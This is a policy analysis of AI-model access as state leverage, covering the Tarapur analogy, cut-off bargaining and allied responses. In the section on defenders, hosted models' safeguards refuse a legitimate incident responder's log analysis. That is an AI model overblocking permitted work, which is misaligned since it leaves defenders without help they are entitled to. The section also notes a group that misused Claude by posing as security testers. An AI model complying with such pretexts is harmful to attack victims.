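A cut-off can do more if the replacement supplier imposes the same conditions. The United States arranged this for India's Tarapur nuclear plant, which it had built under a 1963 agreement that promised enriched uranium until 1993. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and Congress responded in 1978 by barring nuclear exports to any country that refused to place all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. Safeguards are inspections and accounting to detect the diversion of material to weapons. According to an analysis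 quoted in a Nuclear Regulatory Commission document, the bill allowed 18 months for negotiation before this condition took effect.

India refused to open its other facilities to inspection, though Tarapur was already under safeguards. President Carter approved a further shipment, and a Senate attempt to block it failed by 48 votes to 46, ThePrint recounts. In July 1982 the Reagan administration proposed that France take over the fuel supply. That October, India's foreign minister told the upper house of parliament that France would supply the fuel under both the 1963 agreement and the resulting 1971 safeguards agreement (Rajya Sabha, 1982). The plant kept running and the inspections continued. The Christian Science Monitor's *US, India mend diplomatic fences; Mrs. Gandhi seeks to change pro-Soviet image* reported that, under the arrangement, India would reprocess its existing American fuel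 only under international safeguards.

The cut-off did not make India meet the wider condition. India kept some facilities closed to inspectors and tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. In 2008, at Washington's request, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of the main exporting countries, exempted India from some of its rules, although India still did not have safeguards on all its nuclear material (Kerr, 2011, *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*).

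Even the safeguards at Tarapur depended partly on continued supply. India argued that once the agreement ended in 1993, it could use plutonium from the plant's spent fuel for any purpose, including weapons. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a brief written about nine years earlier, disputed this and urged Washington to act while it could still threaten to suspend deliveries through France. In 1993 France adopted the American condition. Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reported that France would continue supplies only if India signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have opened all Indian facilities to inspection. Indian engineers were already planning to replace enriched uranium with a fuel containing plutonium from Tarapur's spent fuel. According to India Environment Portal's *US lifts embargo*, however, India went on to buy French fuel under an interim safeguards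 agreement after the original arrangement expired.

According to Sarkar (2018), State Department officials worried before the dispute that if the United States did not supply reactors, another country might supply them with weaker safeguards. The United States avoided this at Tarapur by choosing the replacement supplier and agreeing on terms with it. A government that loses an American AI model can download an open-weight one, and no supplier can require inspections as a condition. The comparison also suits hosted access better than a delivered copy, because model weights do not run out as nuclear fuel does. An AI supplier could still copy part of the Tarapur arrangement by letting a suspended government move to another hosted model whose developer had agreed to apply the same limits.

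### Narrower controls and access for defenders

Suspending one agency's account, as Microsoft did, avoids most of the downsides of a broad cut-off. A supplier can also block one function, such as writing code that exploits a vulnerability, for all its customers. But defenders often need the same functions as attackers.

Safeguards on hosted AI models hindered Hugging Face's response to the July intrusion. The company wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents, which meant giving a model large amounts of real attack code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards on the hosted models it tried first blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Fable 5 had returned about two weeks earlier with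 a stricter filter, but Hugging Face did not specify which safeguards had blocked its work. Its staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

A hostile government that had lost its American model could have switched to GLM-5.2 just as easily. A good substitute therefore reduces the harm that revocation can prevent. It also reduces the harm that a mistaken cut-off does to defenders who have the computing power to run it. Hugging Face advises defenders to test such a model and have it ready before an attack.

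Under differential access, suppliers give vetted defenders functions that they deny to other users. OpenAI has such a scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and added Hugging Face to it after the intrusion (OpenAI, 2026). By then Hugging Face had already begun its investigation with an open-weight model. A supplier licensing a model to a government would do better to vet the national cyber agency when the licence begins and agree that the agency keeps its access if the supplier suspends other ministries. The June 2026 suspension initially had no such exemption, and the one Commerce added two weeks later left out defenders in allied governments.

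Vetting has to establish who the users are, because their stated purpose proves little. The Chinese group that misused Claude in 2025 got the model to help by claiming to be doing defensive security testing. An intruder could steal a cyber agency's credentials, or a hostile government could run its attacks through the agency. In either case the exemption would protect the attacker, so the supplier would need to monitor exempt accounts more closely than ordinary ones.

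### Would a government accept the monitoring?

Microsoft's privacy commitments limited its investigation. Smith said the company never accessed the ministry's content and relied on its own business records, such as financial statements and internal emails. These contained evidence that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. A company can detect an unusual amount of activity from such records, but not what a government is doing with the service. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft's commitments prevented it from accessing.

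Employees who work closely with a customer may know more, but they may not report it. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use* reported that several employees managing projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were still reservists there. Microsoft has since promised to strengthen its checks before signing national-security contracts and to review how it oversees employees' security clearances in some foreign countries. It has also opened an anonymous reporting channel for employees. The checks before signing may help most, since they happen before a government depends on the service.

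A supplier would detect far more if software examined every prompt and answer. But this could expose a government's diplomatic and intelligence work to a foreign company and to any state that could compel the company to share it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Farrell and Newman's term "panopticon effect" for the power of a state at the hub of a network to watch the traffic passing through it. Even Hugging Face, a private company, saw an advantage in using GLM-5.2 because the attack data and the credentials in it never left the company's own systems.

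One compromise is to run the monitor on the customer's premises and send the supplier only brief alerts, perhaps after review by a third party that both governments trust. This could work well against stolen credentials or an agent that exceeds its instructions, because the customer wants to catch those too. It is much weaker when the customer government itself misuses the model. Remote attestation could confirm that nobody had altered the monitor, but officials could move the forbidden work to an unmonitored model.

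Governments may well accept close monitoring of a model that drafts letters or answers questions about benefits, but they are likely to refuse it for intelligence and military planning, where deliberate misuse could do the most harm. If they move that work to an air-gapped copy to keep it private, the supplier can no longer detect misuse or revoke access.

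## When does the threat of a cut-off give leverage?

When a government depends on a foreign model, the supplier state may threaten to cut off access to win concessions in a dispute about tariffs, defence or anything else. The threat gives more leverage the harder it would be for the customer to manage without the model, and the more the customer believes that giving in will keep the model running.

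### Chokepoints and hold-up

The idea of a chokepoint, which Woodward and Rogoyski apply to AI, comes from Farrell and Newman (2019). They argue that the networks carrying the world's payments and data tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining the hubs that most others already use. Businesses built these hubs for efficiency, but a state with authority over one can shut others out. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines this power as a bargaining advantage that comes from a position in a network.

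A state needs domestic institutions that can order a hub to act, as well as authority over the hub. The United States and its allies had such institutions in financial messaging. Banks rely on SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, to send payment instructions, and in 2012 it disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions. Farrell and Newman found that on the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information but had no comparable means of making them exclude whole countries. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to fill that gap for AI models, although its authority over hosted access remains in doubt.

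AI models fit the theory imperfectly. A bank that wants to leave SWIFT has to persuade other banks to leave with it, whereas a ministry can change its model alone. The ministry's dependence looks more like what Farrell and Newman call bilateral dependence, where one state relies on another for a good it cannot get elsewhere. This dependence shrinks as soon as an adequate substitute appears.

Economists call a related danger the hold-up problem, which Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian analysed in 1978. A buyer that has invested heavily in working with one supplier loses much of that investment if it leaves, so the supplier can demand more than the buyer would have accepted at the start. A ministry makes this kind of investment when it rewrites software for a model, obtains security approval and trains staff. It can make suppliers compete before it signs, but afterwards the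 supplier can raise its demands by roughly the cost of switching.

A contract can fix the price in advance, but it cannot cover every later demand, and the supplier state is usually not a party to it. A buyer that foresees hold-up may therefore buy less or pay to keep a second supplier, which can hurt the seller even if the seller never makes an unreasonable demand.

### How large a concession a threat can buy

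Say that keeping the model is worth V to the customer and its fallback is worth F. If the customer refuses a demand, the supplier cuts it off with probability p. Refusing then has an expected value of (1 − p)V + pF, which is the same as V − p(V − F). Conceding gives the customer V minus the cost of the concession, as long as the supplier then leaves the model alone. The customer does better to concede if the concession costs less than

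p(V − F).

With V = 100, F = 60 and p = 0.5, the limit is 20. The customer would accept a demand that left it 15 worse off, but not one that left it 30 worse off. If its fallback improves to 85, the limit drops to 7.5, even though V and p have not changed.

The better fallback is therefore worth paying for even if the customer never switches to it. If the supplier asks for as much as it can get, raising F from 60 to 85 saves the customer 12.5.

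A fallback also becomes more useful as a cut-off goes on. A ministry with no tested replacement may have almost nothing to use on the first day, but may have moved most of its work to one after two months. The threat of a long suspension is therefore less frightening than one would expect from the disruption in the first week, at least to a government that can wait.

The formula leaves out what the supplier loses by carrying out its threat and whether the customer will keep the model if it complies.

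A supplier that cuts off a customer loses revenue and goodwill, and its home state may lose military or intelligence cooperation. The customer will take these losses into account when it estimates p. Suppose the supplier would gain 20 from a concession and lose 15 from a cut-off. If it has to carry out the threat whenever the customer refuses, the threat is worth making only if the chance of success is above 15 ÷ 35, or about 43 per cent. However, a government could be readier to act than a company, because it may not bear all the losses. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made the decision and Anthropic lost the sales.

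The second condition is assurance that complying will prevent a cut-off. If the customer still has a chance q of losing the model after it complies, conceding reduces its risk by only p − q, and the limit becomes (p − q)(V − F).

| Case | Chance of a cut-off after refusing (p) | Chance of a cut-off after complying (q) | Fallback (F) | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50% | 0% | 60 | 20 |
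| Better fallback | 50% | 0% | 85 | 7.5 |
| Before the customer builds its systems around the model | 50% | 0% | 90 | 5 |
| Supplier reluctant to bear its own loss | 10% | 0% | 60 | 4 |
| Doubtful assurance | 50% | 20% | 60 | 12 |
| Compliance makes no difference | 50% | 50% | 60 | 0 |

### Why a threat needs an assurance

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, illustrated the point about assurance in *Arms and Influence* (1966) with a gunman who threatens to shoot anyone who takes another step. The threat gives people a reason to stop only if they believe he won't shoot them once they do. Schelling also thought it was harder to make someone act than to deter them from acting, because the target has to know exactly what would satisfy the demand and may fear that one concession will invite another. In the starting case above, a customer that expected three successive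 demands costing 8 each would refuse the first, because together they would cost more than 20.

The United States has found it hard to give such assurances, even to allies. It deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of denial led Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe also had industrial and commercial reasons for Galileo, so fear of denial does not explain all of the spending, but decades of alliance did not persuade European governments to rely on GPS alone.

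Woodward and Rogoyski expect AI suppliers to have more trouble giving assurances, because private companies own the models and answer to shareholders and creditors as well as their home government. Frequent changes in US policy add to the difficulty, since even a president's sincere promise of continued access cannot bind the next president. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes how the Trump administration relaxed controls on some advanced chips while Congress tried to tighten them, and it advises middle powers to be careful about entrusting their security to AI systems they do not control.

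### Evidence from arms supplies and sanctions

There are too few cases to measure how governments respond to threats to cut off AI models. The closest evidence comes from weapons, which also need the supplier's continuing support, and from economic sanctions.

John Sislin's *Arms as Influence* (1994) lists 191 attempts by the United States to influence other governments through arms transfers between 1950 and 1992, and counts 80 of them (42 per cent) as successes. Trevor Thrall and Caroline Dorminey re-examined his list in *Risky Business* (2018), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute. They noted that in 30 of the successes the United States had obtained such things as military bases, raw materials or further arms sales, so those cases look more like purchases than coercion.

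*US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (2011), by Patricia Sullivan, Brock Tessman and Xiaojun Li, examined how military aid related to recipients' behaviour from 1990 to 2004. With limited exceptions, countries became less cooperative towards the United States as their military aid increased. Washington also tended to cut aid after countries cooperated, rather than reward them. One possible explanation for the lack of cooperation is that recipients who know the United States needs them can take the aid and ignore its requests. However, the study measured levels of aid, not responses to threats, and a government that ignores a generous supplier might still give way to an explicit threat.

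The standard collection of sanctions cases is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues. Its 2007 edition counts 34 per cent of 204 episodes as at least partly successful, and about half of those in which the sanctioning state wanted only a modest change of policy. These judgements are contestable. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes listed in an earlier edition and accepted only five. In most of the others, he thought that force had decided the outcome or that the target had not really conceded.

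Allies may be easier to coerce than rivals. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Drezner argued that a government gives up less to a rival, because it expects the rival to use any advantage against it in later disputes. An ally worries less about this and concedes more. Yet states prefer to sanction rivals, even though sanctions achieve less against them, because a breach with an ally would be more damaging. If Drezner is right, coercing an ally makes the next attempt harder, because the ally begins to expect further conflict.

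Lists of sanctions probably understate how often threats work, since a successful threat never has to be carried out and may stay private. Nicholas Miller made this argument about nuclear weapons in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). In the mid-1970s, American officials warned South Korea that buying a French plant for extracting plutonium would endanger American support, including help with its civilian reactors. South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. India, which was less dependent, did not give in during the Tarapur dispute. The contrast fits the formula well, but South Korea had an unusual amount at stake because it relied on the United States for its defence against the North. Few governments would lose anything comparable if their access to an AI model were cut off.

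### The March 2025 pause in intelligence for Ukraine

In March 2025 the United States briefly cut off Ukraine, a partner at war, from a digital service as well as from weapons. A televised meeting between Presidents Trump and Zelensky had broken down on 28 February. The administration paused military aid on 3 March, and on 5 March CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed a pause in intelligence sharing. On 7 March Maxar, an American satellite company, said the government had suspended Ukrainian accounts in a federal programme that distributes commercial satellite images. The satellites kept working and other customers kept their access, much as a hosted AI model would keep running for other users if its developer blocked one government's account.

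Washington wanted Ukraine to commit to peace negotiations but did not publish precise terms. Mike Waltz, the national security adviser, said the president would consider lifting the pause once the two sides had arranged talks and taken steps to build confidence. On 11 March, at a meeting in Jeddah, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, on the condition that Russia accept it too. The United States immediately resumed military aid and intelligence sharing.

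The order of events suggests that the pressure worked, but it does not show how much the intelligence pause contributed. On 4 March, before Ratcliffe confirmed the pause, Zelensky called the White House meeting regrettable, proposed a truce in the air and at sea, and offered to sign a minerals agreement that Washington wanted. Weapons deliveries and intelligence sharing stopped within days of each other, so nobody can separate their effects. Ukraine's concession also depended on Russia accepting the full ceasefire. Russia did not, so Ukraine never had to carry out the concession.

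The military harm is equally hard to isolate. Russian troops recaptured much of the territory that Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region during those days, and some Ukrainian soldiers blamed the loss of intelligence, but Russia had already been gaining ground there. France said it was still sharing its own intelligence, which gave Ukraine a partial fallback, though a week was too short to test how good it was.

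Even if the pause did bring about the Jeddah agreement, a cut-off might not move a government in peacetime. Ukraine was fighting for survival and could not quickly replace American support. A country that lost a translation or coding model would have more time and better substitutes. Ukraine could also see that access returned as soon as it agreed, which is the assurance Schelling thought a threat needs.

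### Terms for the United Arab Emirates

Washington has relied more on promises of access than on threats in its dealings with the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates want to become a centre for AI and need American chips to do it. In December 2023 the head of G42, the country's main AI company, told the Financial Times that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In May 2025 the two governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. According to the White House, the Emirates promised to finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those they built at home, and to bring their national-security rules closer to American ones.

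Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that from July 2026 the Emirati government and approved companies no longer needed US licences for AI chips and servers. The companies include G42 and American firms operating in the country, such as Amazon and xAI. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that a shipment still needs a licence unless its final recipient and every end user are on the approved list. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) links the change to Emirati commitments to protect sensitive American technology.

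Besides chip security, Commerce cited Emirati help against Iran, including during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026, and Emirati investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States, Freifeld adds. The exchange seems to have given both sides something they wanted, so the investment cannot all count as a concession to pressure. The United States also depends on the Emirates, because it needs their help against Iran and its companies run data centres there. Carrying out a threat to cut off the Emirates would therefore do considerable harm to American interests.

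Commerce offered Qatar a similar arrangement in November 2026. It promised to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, on condition that the recipients control physical and remote access and verify their customers (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Two-thirds of the chips would go to data centres that American companies operate, and Commerce will monitor compliance throughout. Staged deliveries give the United States leverage because it can withhold the next one, although it cannot easily recall chips already in Doha.

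The US Commerce Department made an open threat the same month in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, though it exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. A country that tolerates evasion could face new licence requirements or a lower status under US export law. It could also face import restrictions, which would hurt exporters with no connection to AI. The demand is clearer than the one Ukraine faced, but a government may struggle to prove that it does not tolerate smuggling.

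### The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump established by executive order in 2025, tries to get foreign customers to choose American technology in the first place. Under the programme, groups of companies offer complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) lists reducing other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries as one of the programme's aims. Americans must normally own at least 51 per cent of the company that owns the model. An open-weight model can also qualify if an American-owned company deploys and supports it, but the programme excludes all models from Chinese developers.

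Companies submitted 78 applications, and in November the Commerce Department chose 33 consortia (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). The programme's name now includes "SI", for "Super Intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments, and the chosen consortia may get faster export reviews and help finding federal finance.

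Applicants have a stronger case if they propose a market where American support could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. Such a buyer has a good fallback when it signs, so the United States has little leverage and has to offer an attractive deal. If the buyer takes the whole package, switching later may mean replacing its chips and applications as well as its model, which makes its fallback less valuable. The programme could therefore give the United States more leverage after the buyer signs, even if nobody designed it to do so.

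The programme's call requires applicants to describe how they will protect privacy and security, but not to promise continued supply. Selection does not guarantee an export licence either. The buyer therefore bears the risk that American policy will change after it has invested, and a Chinese competitor can point this out. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) want the administration to treat the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. If statecraft means making countries rely on American AI for the long term, a credible promise not to exploit them would probably achieve more than a faster licence review.

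### One switch for two purposes

A supplier state that keeps one power of revocation for both safety and bargaining will find it less useful for each.

When a supplier uses the threat of a cut-off for bargaining, safety suffers first, because a customer that suspects coercion has reason to hide problems. A ministry that discovers stolen credentials should tell its supplier at once, but during a trade dispute it may hesitate if the supplier could use the report as a pretext for suspension. It may resist monitoring for the same reason. The supplier may therefore detect less misuse, and the power to cut off access loses much of its value for safety.

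Leverage can also make a supplier too lenient, because bargaining rewards useful allies, while a safety rule should apply to them as strictly as to unhelpful ones. The two considerations can mix, as in the Emirati rule, which promised favourable review of chip applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment company. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX had used a digital currency from a business affiliated with President Trump's family to make a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected and called for Lutnick to testify. The investment does not prove that anyone bought favourable treatment, but outsiders will find it harder to believe that security alone decided who received chips.

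A state that presents coercion as safety also finds it harder to bargain, because it cannot openly say what it wants. If Washington suspended a model over a supposed security flaw and then offered to restore it in return for lower tariffs, it would reveal that the flaw was not the reason. If it did not mention tariffs, the customer would not know which concession to make. Real safety suspensions also weaken the threat, because the customer might lose the model even if it complied. In the starting case, adding an independent 20 per cent chance of a safety cut-off reduces the largest concession the customer would make from 20 to 16.

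Some ambiguity may be useful to a supplier. Schelling also wrote about threats that leave something to chance, and a government unsure what would trigger a cut-off might behave more cautiously in general. This uncertainty could deter plainly hostile acts, such as passing model access to a sanctioned military. Ambiguity is much less useful for obtaining a particular concession, and a cautious government can also respond by depending less on the supplier.

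The June 2026 suspension looks more like a safety measure than an attempt to coerce allies. The published conditions for restoring the models were about Anthropic's security work, and no allied government is known to have received a demand. But Lutnick's first letter came without an explanation, so allies could suspect other motives. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, described the episode as part of a broader transactional approach to alliances. It quoted Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, who asked that trusted partners help set the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

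## How allied governments have responded

Three days after the Commerce Department's order, allied leaders and American officials met at the G7 summit in Evian, France. Allied governments have since pressed Washington for assurances of access and looked for models they could use if it cut them off again. The EU asked most directly for a guarantee but had not received one by October.

### "Trusted partners" at the G7 and NATO

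Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) described allies as unsettled by the order, which confirmed European fears of an American "kill switch". Woodward and Rogoyski report that President Emmanuel Macron of France, the summit's host, warned publicly that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. Around the opening dinner on 15 June, several delegations talked with American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Lutnick, about a way round the ban that would give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a reprint of a Reuters report.

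The administration went on to approve companies and other organisations rather than trusted countries, which could presumably have used their status for any of their ministries. Commerce's first exemption, later in June, covered a list of American companies and organisations. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" programme that lets companies use advanced models before the public can. An allied government might benefit if a listed firm defends its networks, but the firm would hold the permission.

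NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after Commerce lifted the controls. In *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, Stanciuc (2026) predicted that the official programme would barely mention access to AI, although the delegations were disputing it. European allies wanted Mythos for cyber defence, but at first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it. The allies were also building their own defence AI.

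EU institutions waited much longer for Mythos 5 than the 18 days the suspension lasted. Axios reported that a European Commission spokesman said on 1 July that the EU wanted access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for cyber defenders. He said the EU had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber to use in the meantime. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic's selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

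### Pax Silica and the guarantee the EU did not get

Pax Silica, which the United States announced in December 2025, is an American-led agreement to secure AI supply chains, from critical minerals to chips. Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* lists Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Qatar, Britain and the United Arab Emirates among the early signatories. The EU joined in late June 2026, while Fable 5 was still unavailable.

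Reiners (2026) reports in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that France objected to joining until it received informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls on chip technology, such as the machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, then went to Washington to sign. He first asked for guaranteed future access to advanced American chips and models, but came home without even an informal guarantee.

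The EU had bargaining power because Washington needs European help to break China's hold on critical minerals. It signed anyway, which suggests that it valued membership for other reasons or hoped to negotiate better from inside. The Elcano Royal Institute argues in *Pax Silica* that the American system separates allies, who help build the technology, from clients, who buy chips and services under conditions. The EU joined as an ally, but its access to the leading models is closer to a client's.

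The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* presents membership as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty" and points to the Commission's recently adopted Technological Sovereignty Package. DigiconAsia lists the package's four parts: a second Chips Act, a cloud and AI law with four levels of sovereignty, a strategy for open-source software, and a plan for AI in the energy sector. The Commission released the package on 3 June, nine days before the order to Anthropic, so the order strengthened a policy that Europe had already chosen.

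In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, until American officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason given: "Because they're American companies". By 11 October the administration had reversed its position and developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relays a report in the Telegraph. The reversal restored early access for British testers but did not promise British ministries continued use of any model.

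In November the US proposed turning Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact, for members to endorse in San Francisco on the 15th. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions, the use of the term "superintelligence" and possible limits on their freedom to regulate. The Commission had already resisted such limits in July, when its spokesman said that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation". The EU and Canada have also been planning their own partnership, which Reiners sees partly as a way to strengthen their bargaining position with the US.

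### What Washington told its allies

On 16 July Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American embassies a cable on how to answer talk of a kill switch. The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*, another Reuters report, quotes the cable's central claim, "There is no government 'magic button.'" The cable told diplomats that pausing "narrow uses" of a technology, or testing it for 30 days before release, was not a kill switch. It also told them to promote American products as the best available and to describe efforts to build rival systems from scratch as a waste of money.

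As the cable states, the US government does not operate a switch itself, but Anthropic carried out the June order within hours. The order covered every use of two models by every foreign national. It made little difference to a ministry that lost access whether the government or Anthropic had cut it off. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, concluded that "the US holds a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies" and was willing to use it.

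Jacob Helberg, the under-secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, made a more substantial economic argument in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*. He imagines forty governments each paying for a national cloud and a national model. Each would be copying what the others had made, in a market too small to support it, while American firms moved on to the next invention. He argues that countries should specialise and trade with partners they trust. His example is 5G mobile networks. The United States had no American maker of the core equipment, so its companies bought from allies and concentrated on cloud services, software and AI.

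Helberg is probably right about duplication, given what the fallbacks cost, but as Reiners points out, he does not address why Europe wants sovereignty. The 5G example also leaves out half the American policy. Washington chose its suppliers partly on trust, and it paid rural operators to remove equipment from China's Huawei because it feared what a hostile supplier could do. Helberg's remark that a model will be obsolete within the year gives customers another reason to worry, because a country that relies on trade must be sure of getting the next model as well as the current one.

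### Is the fear exaggerated?

Reiners thinks European fears are overblown. In his account, the June order was a hasty reaction to an alleged jailbreak, and officials used export controls because they had no other tool. He argues that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do so with less damage to America's most profitable companies. He nevertheless recommends that Washington guarantee access, because the fear is pushing Europeans away from American technology whether or not it is justified.

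Woodward and Rogoyski are less reassured, because governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. They accept that American developers earn more and more from foreign customers, which makes a cut-off expensive, but the June order showed that a government can override a company's commercial interest. They also point to institutional changes that came with the order, including a standing process for the government to review models before release and official approval of some developers' customers.

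These arguments are largely compatible, since Reiners is writing about American motives and Woodward and Rogoyski about American capabilities. A customer loses access to the AI model whatever the motive, and in the bargaining model a hasty safety order raises the chance of a cut-off that the customer cannot avoid by complying. The request about British testing gives some support to both sides. It was the second restriction on a close ally within four months, as Woodward and Rogoyski would expect, but it ended within weeks and there is no sign that Washington used it to extract a concession.

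James Lewis, writing for CEPA, the Washington think tank that also published Reiners, thinks officials exaggerated the danger from Mythos. He argues that they could do so again, so worries about American reliability are justified. He expects customers to turn to China rather than Europe. There are early signs of this. Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, mentions a large German technology firm that dropped the French developer Mistral for Chinese open models. ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are also testing such models, although the Commission does not plan to use them in its daily work.

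### What governments are building

*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covered 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries and the EU as of June 2026. About 59 per cent involve infrastructure such as data centres, 32 per cent involve models and 9 per cent involve data. Investment is much more concentrated than the projects are, with the United Arab Emirates and Japan accounting for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed total. Outside the ten largest spenders, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These totals include announced plans as well as money already spent, so they overstate what exists.

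More than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partnerships include an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. The index concludes that building a national data centre mostly moves a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another. That move can still be worthwhile, because Washington can stop a hosted model within hours, while chips already installed normally keep working, so the country would have years to find replacements.

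The table compares five fallbacks. Most of the costs come from Woodward and Rogoyski, and the times are rough estimates.

| Fallback | Cost | Time to set up | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second hosted supplier | Mainly staff time to adapt and test software twice | Weeks to months | The second supplier and its home state |
| Domestic computing capacity | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | One to several years | Foreign chips, usually American |
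| Stored open weights | Very little, if the computing capacity exists | Days if tested in advance, otherwise months | Chips, and a developer willing to publish the next version |
| Pooled regional project | Billions of dollars, shared | Several years | Chips, and the partner governments |
| Training a frontier model | Billions of dollars, rising with each generation | Several years, then continual rebuilding | Chips, electricity and scarce researchers |

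In June a second American supplier would have been enough for many users, because the order named only two models from one company. The EU, for example, had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. But the same month OpenAI limited the release of its next models at the US government's request, so government action can restrict access to two American suppliers at once. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend at least two suppliers, preferably in different producer countries, plus an open-weight model. Many organisations already use several suppliers because prices and quality change so often, which lowers the extra cost of following this recommendation.

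**Domestic computing capacity.** Projects in the CNAS index range from a $4.2 million grant for shared computing at the University of Cape Town to a $3.54 billion government cloud in Abu Dhabi with more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Spain is building a health-focused AI centre for $97 million. Britain's public AI capacity grew about tenfold within a year of a plan published in January 2025, but a £750 million national supercomputer is not due until 2030. A government that starts building capacity only after its access to a model is cut off will therefore wait a long time, unless it can rent or commandeer machines already in the country.

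**Pooled regional projects.** The EU hopes to raise €200 billion for AI, part of it for four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate the capital cost of one such cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, too much for most member states to pay alone. Industrial electricity costs about twice as much in Europe as in America, which makes the cluster more expensive to run. A completed gigafactory would still be much smaller than Colossus 2, the data centre of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which has about 550,000 chips.

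Forecasts put the cost of training a frontier model at $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027. The computers and power supply cost far more, nearly $40 billion for a data centre that draws one gigawatt. Woodward and Rogoyski find that no country outside the United States and China is on a credible path to training one independently.

More governments are nevertheless training their own models from scratch, partly because they fear losing access to foreign ones. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds that models trained from scratch make up about 40 per cent of all model projects. All of them lag far behind the leading models, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights. One of the largest is A.X K1, which has 519 billion weights and was trained with government support by a consortium led by the South Korean company SK Telecom. Its main training run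 used up to 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days, which is at most 2.7 million chip-hours, or roughly $8 million at $3 per chip-hour.

A small model can still be useful for a particular job. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a national model trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. The adapted model translated them better than Llama Scout, an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

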